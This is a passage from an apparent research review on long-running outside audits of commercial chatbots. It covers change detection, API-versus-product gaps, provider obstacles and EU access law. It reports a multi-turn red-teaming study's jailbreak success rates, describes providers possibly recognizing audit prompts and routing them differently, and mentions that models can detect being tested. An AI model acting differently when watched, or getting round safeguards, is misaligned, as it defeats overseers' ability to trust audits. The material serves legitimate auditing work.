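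In an audit that runs for years, the model may change long after monitoring began, when a bettor has already lost most of the original dollar. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a method that adds a fresh dollar before every bet:

*M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λr_t)*

Here *r_t* is the newest text's score minus the average score of a stored baseline sample, on the feature the bettor currently suspects has changed. With an alarm at $1,000, false alarms should come at least 1,000 observations apart on average. That guarantee is exact only for very large baseline samples, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments. An auditor can instead cap the chance of a false alarm over the audit's whole life. According to *E-detectors* (2022), the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time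 before the change.

The researchers tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that kept updating their estimate of what had changed detected the update faster than those that tracked a fixed feature. One of them used an LLM to suggest features in plain language, and showed that doctors needed to restructure drafts or cut unnecessary text less often after the update. Such a monitor could detect changes that no one thought to include in a scoring rule. But because it works on a stream of real documents, a change in the patients could also trigger it.

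### Screen first, then rerun

Few auditors can run enough repeats to settle every question in every round. A practical solution is to screen the whole panel at low cost and rerun only the topics that seem to have changed. The screen can be one answer per question, a CUSUM chart for each topic, or an alarm from logprob tracking. It can tolerate some false alarms because it is used only to choose which topics to rerun.

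Before the audit starts, the auditor should preregister the second stage by publishing a dated plan. The plan states what triggers a rerun, which pages and controls the rerun will include, how many repeats each will get, which scorer the auditor will use, and what result will count as a change. This prevents the auditor from choosing afterward whichever page or threshold gives the most striking result. The final test should use only the new answers.

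Screening 52 categories every week at the 5 percent threshold would produce about 135 false alarms a year. If each alarm led to an independent rerun at a 1 percent threshold, only one or two would remain.

The rerun should cover all the topic's pages, not just those that switched, along with controls of similar length that the model sometimes refuses. The auditor then calculates:

*net change = (topic after − topic before) − (controls after − controls before)*

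If refusals on abortion rise by 30 points and those on the controls by 25, most of the rise is not specific to abortion.

The rerun has to be quick, because the change may not last. It also needs figures from before the change, which Dai and colleagues lacked, so the auditor should collect repeated answers on the most important topics at the start and again after every confirmed change. At AI Watchman's cost per page, 100 baseline answers from GPT-4.1 for each of the ten abortion pages would have cost about $18.

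## Do results from the API hold for the chat product?

Most of the audits described so far tested an API, but more than 900 million people a week used ChatGPT itself in 2026. If the API and ChatGPT give different answers, accurate findings about the API may not hold for what the public sees.

### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

In the most careful comparison so far, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to the closest matching API model for each. Six of their nine benchmarks test general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. Websites are slow to query, so for these six the researchers used a shortened set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659. The other three benchmarks test social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

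The researchers asked each question five times on each route and collected about 102,000 answers. They used matched accounts and fresh browser profiles, turned off tools such as web search where they could, and scored both sets of answers with the same software. Their program waited until every browser window and API connection was ready, then submitted each question on both routes at once, so a difference in timing could not explain a difference in the answers.

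All seven systems scored lower in the chat product than through the API. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The table shows the API's lead in points.

| System | Average lead | Largest lead on one benchmark | Lead in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 19.0 (common sense) | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 19.0 (sycophancy) | 1.1 |
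| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 28.4 (sycophancy) | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.8 (sycophancy) | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 (sycophancy) | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 8.7 (common misconceptions) | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 7.8 (sycophancy) | 1.6 |

The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post is paired with a version that puts the poster in the wrong, and a model fails if it sides with the poster in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27 percent of the pairs through the API and on 56 percent on Claude's website. This benchmark accounts for more than a third of the API's average lead, which would be about 2.4 points without it. GPT-5.3 Instant, however, scored higher in ChatGPT than through the API on three of the nine benchmarks.

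Consistency, or how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong, was 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent in the products. Runs therefore disagreed 3.1 percent of the time through the API and 5.2 percent in the products, so an auditor needs about 1.7 times as many repeats in the products for the same precision.

The researchers also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark and compared the rankings from the two routes. The average correlation was only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order on both routes. It ranged from 0.07 for school mathematics to 0.96 for expert knowledge. The low values are weaker evidence of a difference between the routes than they seem, because the systems' scores on those benchmarks are very close. On a 96-question test of academic subjects, all seven scored between about 92 and 96 percent, so a single question could change the order.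 Two sets of API runs would also rank such close systems differently, so the correlation between the routes should be compared with the correlation between those two sets.

### Can an auditor reproduce the product through the API?

If the gap between the API and the chat product came only from the system prompt, the auditor could add that prompt to each API request and keep testing through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with five systems, using publicly circulating copies of the prompts. Consistency on the API fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the products' 94.8 percent.

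The accuracy gap is harder to interpret. The researchers report that its average size, ignoring direction, barely changed when the system prompt was added, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual gaps they list average less, 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it. When positive and negative gaps in the same list are allowed to cancel, the average falls from 3.4 points to 0.5. The prompts lowered the API's overall score almost to the products' level, but often on the wrong benchmarks, so an auditor who checked only the overall average would have thought the API with the prompt matched the product well. On a sentence-completion test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88 percent through the API and 91 percent in ChatGPT, but only 63 percent through the API with the system prompt. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent through the API and 68 percent on the website, and the prompt raised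 the API's score to 88.

Other settings helped even less. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight.

The models themselves may also have differed, since Wang and colleagues could match them only by name. One result that looks especially suspicious is on a common-sense benchmark, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, two runs of the same question agreed only 77.5 percent of the time. ChatGPT may have sent some of those requests to another model, but the study cannot show this. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between separate accounts, but they checked this only on the social bias questions. The ChatGPT accounts were also on the Enterprise plan, which most users do not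 have.

Wang and colleagues add that moving from the API to the product can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they compare the API's average lead over ChatGPT, in which opposite gaps could cancel, with the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, ignoring direction. The API's lead is about 5 points by either method, because ChatGPT scored lower on all nine benchmarks. The average difference between the versions is 4.5 points if direction is ignored, but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks and 14 points higher on sycophancy, for a net change of −1.3. Going back a version would therefore have slightly raised the average score on these tests. The version comparison also used GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the gap between the API and ChatGPT is about as large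 as the typical difference between two versions on a single benchmark.

### How to automate a chat product

Wang and colleagues have published their program, which operates the websites through an ordinary Chrome browser. Its procedure would also suit a continuous audit.

1. Log in by hand. At the start of a run, a person signs in to each account in its own browser profile, and the program checks that the chat box works.
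2. Open a new conversation and select the model again before every question.
3. Type the prompt instead of pasting it. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, which changed the question.
4. Check the page twice a second, and treat an answer as finished only when two separate signs on the page agree.
5. Save the whole page and extract the text later. If the website's layout changes, the auditor can correct the extraction without asking the question again.
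6. Retry technical failures but never refusals. The program refreshes the page after 90 seconds without an answer and starts a new conversation after ten minutes. A refusal counts as an answer.

To avoid overloading the websites, the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that rate, a panel of 400 questions with ten repeats would take 80 hours, while an API would take a single night. Automation can also fail altogether, and providers' terms may restrict it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) entered every prompt by hand after the ChatGPT and Gemini websites blocked their program.

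### Delusions, refusals and harmful requests

Audits often concern behavior that, unlike a benchmark question, has no right answer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied long conversations in which a user slides into conspiracy theories or mania. An open model, Kimi K2, played the user. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of four systems: GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and the same two models through the API. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

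Two assistants checked each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, ChatGPT | Helpful, API | Helpful, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

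GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API. GPT-5 seems to have behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT, but with only 14 conversations per system, that difference could be due to chance. The two assistants' ratings agreed only moderately, but Kirgis and colleagues found the same overall pattern whichever grader they used. The gap for GPT-4o was wide at the start of the conversation and had closed by about the fifteenth turn.

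These API results came from aliases that OpenAI provides so that developers can test the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 alias points to the snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. But OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT may send sensitive conversations to a different model.

In one week of October 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues gave 100 sensitive prompts about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the website. Two of the researchers, two AI judges and a trained classifier assessed how heavily each answer was moderated. They concluded that the websites consistently moderate more, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge.

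| Judge | Gemini: website stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Splits like those in the researchers' and GPT-4o's judgments would not be unusual if the website and the API were equally strict (the smallest of the four p-values is 0.12). Only Claude's judgments showed a clear difference, and they matched the researchers' on only 14 percent of the ChatGPT comparisons. The classifier, which judged each answer separately, labeled 86 percent of ChatGPT's website answers and 26 percent of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, the figures were 78 percent on the website and 89 percent through the API. Each prompt had only one answer from the website and one from the API, so some of the differences would have appeared even if the researchers had sent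 each prompt to the same API twice. Answer length differed much more clearly. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested whether a determined user could obtain the kinds of harmful content covered by a Canadian bill, including help with self-harm, incitement and terrorism. An attacking model had up to 20 turns to get each of ten harmful outputs, in English and in French, with up to three attempts each. A second model judged whether the attacker had succeeded. Through the API, the attacks succeeded in 62 percent of runs against ChatGPT, 62 percent against Gemini and 2 percent against Claude. On the websites, they succeeded in 38 percent of runs against ChatGPT, 67 percent against Gemini and about 7 percent against Claude.

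With 60 runs per route, only ChatGPT's difference is large enough to take seriously, and its cause is unclear. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while ChatGPT's website mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5. Users benefit from the lower rate whatever the cause, but the cause matters to anyone tracking ChatGPT through the API, because the gap could disappear when OpenAI serves a different model. Steel et al. and Kirgis et al. also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, so the host could account for part of their gaps.

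### News and health sources

A chat product and its API can also cite different sources. In a study reported by the technology site The Decoder, researchers from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research spent five weeks collecting more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, supplied about 13 percent of the references on the website and 2 percent through the API. One of them, welt.de, was the most cited source on the website but ranked 61st on the API. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6 percent of the sources on the website and 12.2 percent through the API. The API cited encyclopedias much more often than the website did.

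An API audit would therefore have largely missed the prominence of a company that does business with OpenAI. The comparison cannot show that the agreement caused this prominence, because the website also favored other established media.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the websites that chat products and APIs cited when answering questions about mental health. For English questions, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites, while the API model gpt-5.4-mini cited only 21. The gap was much smaller for Google (468 for Gemini and 457 for the API) and Perplexity (221 for the chat product and 174 for the API). The study could not separate the effect of the product from that of a different underlying model. But because the gap varied so much between companies, an auditor cannot measure it for one provider and apply it to another.

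### AI Watchman's "emulated ChatGPT"

AI Watchman tries to estimate what ChatGPT's users see by combining a GPT model with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text. It does not use the ChatGPT website. Dai and colleagues count a page as refused in this "emulated ChatGPT" if the model refuses to repeat it or the endpoint flags it.

This assumes that ChatGPT hides anything the endpoint flags. Dai and colleagues base the assumption on earlier research into ChatGPT's website, and it greatly affects the result. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and the endpoint flagged 2.4 percent. The combined rate is between 2.4 percent, if the endpoint flagged every page that GPT-5 refused, and 3.6 percent, if it flagged none of them. Between half and two-thirds of the emulated refusals are therefore pages that GPT-5 did not refuse to repeat.

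Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption that ChatGPT hid everything the endpoint flagged, at least for 2026. Steel and colleagues saw no visible block in any of their 60 runs on the ChatGPT website in May and June of that year, although 23 of them ended with the full harmful content. If the assumption held, some of those answers would probably have disappeared. ChatGPT may have worked differently in 2025, and the endpoint may not flag all such content. The emulation also leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and its routing between models.

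Someone could test the assumption in a day by entering into ChatGPT all the pages that the endpoint flags and GPT-5 repeats. The rates above imply that there are between about 37 and 75 of them. If ChatGPT repeated most of them, Dai and colleagues could drop the endpoint from the emulation. For DeepSeek, they rely on the API alone because informal trials suggested that it gave the same results as the website. Testing a similar sample would check this more reliably.

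### The dispute over voting answers

In November 2026, the difference between the two routes became the subject of a public dispute. NPR reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web.

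Both statements could be true, because a safeguard missing from the API can make little difference, or can prevent some errors while the product introduces others. Overall rates can also be similar while results on particular questions differ, as happened with the system prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The useful evidence would be a table showing, for the same questions asked on both routes on the same day, how many Claude got wrong only through the API and how many only on the web.

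Anthropic's objection is reasonable, particularly for questions about deadlines and polling places, where a product that searches the web may have newer information than a model without search. But an auditor can't assume that the API makes a chatbot look worse. In Wang and colleagues' study, all three Claude models scored higher on expert knowledge through the API than through the chat product, with search turned off in both. Errors on the API also reach the public when other companies build voting guides or assistants on it without adding their own safeguards.

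### Would a constant gap be enough?

A continuous audit is mainly about change, so it could tolerate a gap that never moved. Let *A* be the refusal rate through the API, *P* the rate in the product, and *G* = *P* − *A* the gap between them. The change in the product between two rounds is:

*P₂ − P₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (G₂ − G₁)*

If the gap is constant, the last bracket is zero and the API shows the product's trend exactly, even if its level is wrong.

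The little evidence available suggests that the gap between API and chat results often changes when the model does. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, harmful behavior fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5 by 10.8 points per turn through the API and by 5.1 in ChatGPT. The API results showed the right direction but about twice the improvement. GPT-4o had scored 5.3 points higher through the API than in ChatGPT. Subtracting that gap from GPT-5's API score would have given an impossible −3.4 as the estimate for ChatGPT. Using GPT-4o's ratio of ChatGPT to API scores instead would have given 1.1, about half of the actual 2.3.

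A difference between two models in the API can even be reversed in the chat product. On Wang and colleagues' social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking did 1.3 points better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points worse in ChatGPT. On sycophancy it did better in both, by 17 points through the API and 5 in ChatGPT. ChatGPT offered the two as modes at the same time, so they aren't successive versions of one model, but an audit that switched from one to the other would have had the same problem.

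There is much less evidence about what happens to the gap while the model stays the same. The Hamburg study followed both routes for five weeks, which is too short to show whether a gap lasts. Steel and colleagues tested two successive Gemini models but repeated only the API half of their test, so they could not tell whether the website had changed by the same amount. The API version of GPT-5 seemed to reverse its behavior between August and October 2025, but Kirgis and colleagues had no August conversations from ChatGPT itself, so nobody knows whether its users experienced the reversal.

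New weights usually affect both the API and the chat product if both use the same model. A new system prompt, filter or routing rule in the product may not affect the API, and these are the easiest things for a provider to change. API trends are therefore better evidence about the model than about policies on particular topics.

### Checking the API against the product

An auditor who can make only a few queries to the chat product can use them to correct the API results. The auditor runs the whole panel through the API every week and part of it through the chat product once a month. Survey researchers use the same approach, called double sampling, when they have a cheap measurement for everyone and an accurate one for a few.

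Suppose the panel has *n* questions and *m* of them also go to the product. Let *p* be the product's refusal rate on those *m* questions, *a* the API's rate on the same ones, and *A* the API's rate on the whole panel. The corrected estimate is:

*estimated product rate = p + b(A − a)*

The slope, *b*, is the average increase in a question's refusal rate in the product for each one-point increase in its rate on the API. The auditor estimates it from the matched questions. If the sample happened to contain unusually sensitive questions, *a* would be higher than *A* and the formula would lower the estimate.

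How much the API helps depends on *ρ*, the correlation between a question's results on the two routes. If *σ²* is the variance between questions in the product, the variances are approximately:

*product sample alone: σ²/m*

*corrected with the API: σ²[(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/n]*

An auditor might ask 400 questions on the API and repeat 100 of them in the product. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.8, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from 192 product questions. If the correlation is only 0.3, the estimate is as precise as one from 107, so the API adds almost nothing. The auditor can learn from the first matched sample whether the API is worth using as a substitute.

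The auditor should draw the matched questions at random from every topic, then add extra questions on subjects where the product is likely to have its own filters and give those extras less weight in the analysis. Each question should go to both routes at the same time, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and whoever scores the answers should not know which route produced them. In that study, the hour of the day explained hardly any of the variation in correct answers, but simultaneous requests also reduce the risk that an update affects one route's answers and not the other's. Sending the matched questions through the API a second time also helps, because the differences between the two sets of API answers show how much disagreement comes from chance alone. Lipphardt and colleagues' study could not measure this.

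Suppose the auditor asks the 100 matched questions five times on each route every month. At Wang and colleagues' pace, the 500 product queries take about ten hours. If the model refuses a fifth of the questions half the time and always gives the same result on the rest, the standard error of the change in the gap between two months is about 2 points. The auditor would then have an 80 percent chance of noticing a change of about 6 points. (The real figure would be slightly higher, because products answer less consistently than APIs.)

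As with API rounds, it may be better to ask a quarter of the matched questions each week. The auditor should also run the full matched sample at once when the provider replaces the model, when the label in the product changes, or when a test detects a silent change on the API. After a replacement, the old correction no longer applies.

Several months of matched samples show how the gap between the API and the chat product changes. If the changes stay within the margin of error, the weekly API results are a reasonable guide to the product between checks. If the gap varies as much as the refusal rate does, the auditor should stop correcting the API results for it, report the product's refusal rate only from the matched samples, and present the weekly series as a record of the API alone.

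## How can a provider help, hinder or mislead the audit?

The provider usually treats an outside auditor like any other customer. It decides how many questions a customer may send, which settings the customer can use and whether the account stays open. Rules meant for ordinary customers can therefore interrupt an audit even if nobody at the company knows the audit is happening.

### Limits, blocks and terms of service

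Most services limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. When Chauvin and colleagues sent one short request to each of 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, 103 did not return a correct response, many of them because of rate limits, especially on free models. Dropping failed requests may bias the results, because failures are probably most common when a service is busy, and the remaining answers would then come mostly from quiet hours. It is safer to record every failure and try again at a similar time of day.

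Chat products also try to keep bots out, as Lipphardt and colleagues found in their one-week study. If the same block occurred months into a continuous audit, the auditor would have to change methods mid-series.

A provider's terms may forbid scripts on the chat product even if they allow them on the API. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's safeguards. An audit that tries to obtain harmful content, like the Canadian test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, could break such a rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek also restricted impersonation, and it is unclear whether that covers test accounts for invented users. The terms are therefore among the provider's pages that an auditor should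 save in every round.

Providers can also withdraw a feature that an audit depends on. On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output. This blocked the usual form of logprob tracking, which uses one-token requests, for anyone using OpenRouter. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

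The reason for the new minimum is unknown and may have nothing to do with audits. The setting named in the error message, max_output_tokens, belongs to OpenAI's newer Responses API, so OpenRouter may have started using that API. An auditor could work around the limit by requesting 16 tokens and using only the first. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed, an hourly check would cost up to about $1.70 a year instead of 14 cents.

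### Could a provider recognize the audit?

A provider could also recognize an auditor's questions and treat them differently. Zhu and colleagues describe this with a routing function, *q(x)*, which is the probability that prompt *x* goes to some other model instead of the advertised one:

*distribution of answers = (1 − q(x)) × advertised model + q(x) × other model*

If *q(x)* is zero for every question in the panel, the auditor will find nothing wrong, even if half of other users' requests go to the other model. The routing can depend on the prompt's wording or on the account's earlier requests.

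Chauvin and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a provider stores its responses to known test prompts and keeps returning them after the model has changed. They report no case of either kind. They argue that cheating would be risky because others might detect the inconsistencies it could create, and discovery would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is more convincing for a large company that many people test than for a small reseller that hardly anyone tests.

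A provider can easily recognize many audit prompts, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour, or thousands of messages that consist of "repeat after me:" and a Wikipedia page. But sending exactly the same input each time makes the results comparable. Ordinary user questions sent only once, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, are harder to recognize, but drawing new ones for every round makes the results much noisier.

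An auditor can use the fixed panel to measure trends and a set of natural questions to check for special treatment. Suppose refusals on the natural questions rise from 3 to 8 percent while refusals on the panel stay at 3 percent. The auditor needs about 325 new questions in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size. The difference could also arise without special treatment, if the new questions covered more sensitive subjects or the developer trained the model on a published panel. The comparison is fairer if the auditor writes an everyday version of each panel question at the start, keeps them private and uses each one only once.

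A provider can identify an auditor by the account, even when the questions are worded naturally. A university account that sends 400 questions every Monday morning is easy to pick out, and a provider that gives researchers free credits knows which accounts they use. The auditor can send a random share of the questions from an ordinary paid account and compare the answers from the two accounts.

Separately from anything the provider does, some models can themselves detect that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note.

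### What providers said about suspected changes

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some API providers to confirm and explain suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers asked early in the project, so these replies do not cover the changes they detected later. Over the whole monitoring period, they found an average of 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, 1.9 at Lambda, 0.9 at Nebius and 0.4 at xAI. The xAI figure is based on a single change.

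If a provider doesn't answer an auditor's question about an apparent change, it may be because the company doesn't record every adjustment to its servers, so silence isn't evidence that the model changed or that the company has something to hide. But a reply can be very useful. When the host Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers, this showed that a previously unexplained alarm was harmless. Auditors are more likely to get a useful reply if they name the endpoint, give the hours in which the change seems to have happened and attach the data. If they publish the question and the reply, or report that there was none, readers can judge how far the provider cooperated.

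### What cooperation would supply

Providers could help most by publishing a dated log of every change that can affect answers, including changes to system prompts, filters, routing and numerical precision. Auditors could compare their alarms with the log to count false alarms and missed changes, which nobody can do for commercial services today. The log would not need to reveal trade secrets, since an entry such as "filter updated, 14:00 UTC" is enough to date a jump in refusals. Providers could also keep old snapshots available for several months after releasing a replacement, so auditors can test both at the same time.

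Logprobs would make small changes much cheaper to detect, but providers have a reason to withhold them. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used logprobs to work out details of a model's internal structure and reconstruct its prompts. A provider could limit the risk by giving logprobs only to approved researchers, although this would make the researchers' accounts easy to recognize. Providers could also run logprob tracking themselves and publish the results.

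A provider can reduce the cost of an audit by offering free or cheaper access. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programs for outside researchers. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), both grant access for a particular project, and neither renews it automatically. A continuous audit has no natural end date, so it could lose its funding in the middle of a series. The programs' published terms also don't specify researchers' rights to publish their results, so an auditor should get those rights in writing before depending on either program.

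To explain a change on a particular topic, an auditor needs access to the layers around the model. For example, the provider could let the auditor send the same question to the model alone, to the model with its system prompt and to the complete product. If only the complete product refuses, the cause is probably a filter or a routing rule.

Special access requires an agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that it cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The security rules could include company-managed devices and activity logs, but rules that are too strict may prevent evaluators from following up on unexpected findings. An auditor with special access should still send the regular test panel from ordinary accounts, because the provider could change what customers get without changing what the auditor gets through special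 access.

### Can a provider prove which model answered?

A provider could prove cryptographically which model produced an answer. It would first publish a commitment, a value that binds the provider to a specific set of model weights. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the answer came from those weights without revealing them.

The proofs still take too long to produce for routine use. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes several minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights. If each proof took three minutes and the provider made them one at a time, proving a round of 4,000 answers would take 200 hours, more than a week. Proving a random sample of 100 answers would take five hours. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, uses compact fingerprints to greatly reduce the extra computation, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

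A proof about the weights does not cover a filter or system prompt unless the provider includes those in the commitment. If only auditors receive proofs, the provider could still run the advertised model for them and a cheaper one for everyone else, so ordinary users would need to be able to request proofs too.

### Which laws give auditors a right of access?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, is the only measure in the table that gives outside researchers a right of access. That right is to data and does not include permission to run tests.

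| Measure | Who it applies to | Right of access for an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for researchers | People who test in good faith | None. It would protect them from lawsuits and account bans, but is still a proposal |
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Publicly accessible data |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research institutions | Internal data, if a regulator approves the request |
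| AI Act, post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None |
| AI Act, Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced models and the evaluators they work with | None without the developer's agreement |

Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies may take legal action against researchers, as some social media companies have done, and call on legislators to protect audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protection against account suspension as well as legal liability. Suspension may be the more immediate threat to a continuous audit, because it stops the series of tests at once, even if the auditor would win in court. To qualify for protection, researchers would have to show that they had followed agreed rules. Companies can publish permission to test and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use"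 addendum to providers' terms, for research with ethical oversight.

### What the Digital Services Act offers

In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Digital Services Act covered language models. On August 31, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

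ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover everything people do with it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users, and that many chats involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled.

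Article 40(12) may be of limited use for auditing a chatbot. It gives researchers a right to collect public data, such as existing social media posts, but ChatGPT writes most of its answers in private chats. The right also does not clearly include permission to send thousands of automated questions. The European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to need the data for studying "systemic risks", such as risks to elections. That appears to exclude companies that audit a model because they build products on it.

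Article 40(4) could provide data that outside tests lack, such as internal refusal rates by topic or the dates of filter changes. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, has already requested internal data on an AI product, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the AI-written summary.

The process has been slow, however. In 2024, before the detailed rules existed, researchers made 27 requests across all EU countries and obtained no meaningful data (*Regulating pressing systemic risks*). The new procedure opened in October 2025, and researchers requested TikTok data on the first day. About 80 working days later, they learned that their request had failed five of seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access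 for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). At that pace, the data could help explain an old change, but would arrive too late for one that lasts a week.

A study of social media gives some evidence of what companies supply under Article 40(12). In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around the 2024 US election and the 2025 German election. They found about 50 percent of the Instagram posts and 75 percent of the TikTok posts in the companies' research APIs.

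Much of TikTok's gap may be due to deleted or hidden posts, since 23 percent of the posts were no longer available on TikTok itself by early March 2025. Only 54 percent of political posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. Instagram's gap came largely from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5 percent of the recorded posts.

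Such improvements can distort a long data series. Under Meta's successive rules, the share of these posts open to researchers would have risen from 51 to 98 percent without any change in what Instagram showed its users. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available. A similar rule for chatbots could force auditors to destroy their evidence of earlier answers. Auditors should therefore keep the answers they collect themselves separate from data they receive under the DSA.

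The Commission can enforce these rights. It fined X €120 million in a case partly about researchers' access to data, and it has preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of Article 40(12). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026).

### What the AI Act requires

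The AI Act's rules on post-market monitoring require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform in use. These rules do not give outside auditors a right to see the data, and they do not apply to a general chatbot merely because millions of people use it.

The Act's Code of Practice covers general-purpose models and calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the code does not explain what this means in practice. It proposes specific levels of access and finds that evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. Clearer levels would help evaluators who already work with a developer, but an auditor without that relationship would still have only a customer's access.

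## What have long-running audits found, and would they have caught known failures?

In one of the largest continuous audits so far, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024, during the US presidential campaign and the week after the vote. The audit, reported in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, used only the access that any customer can buy.

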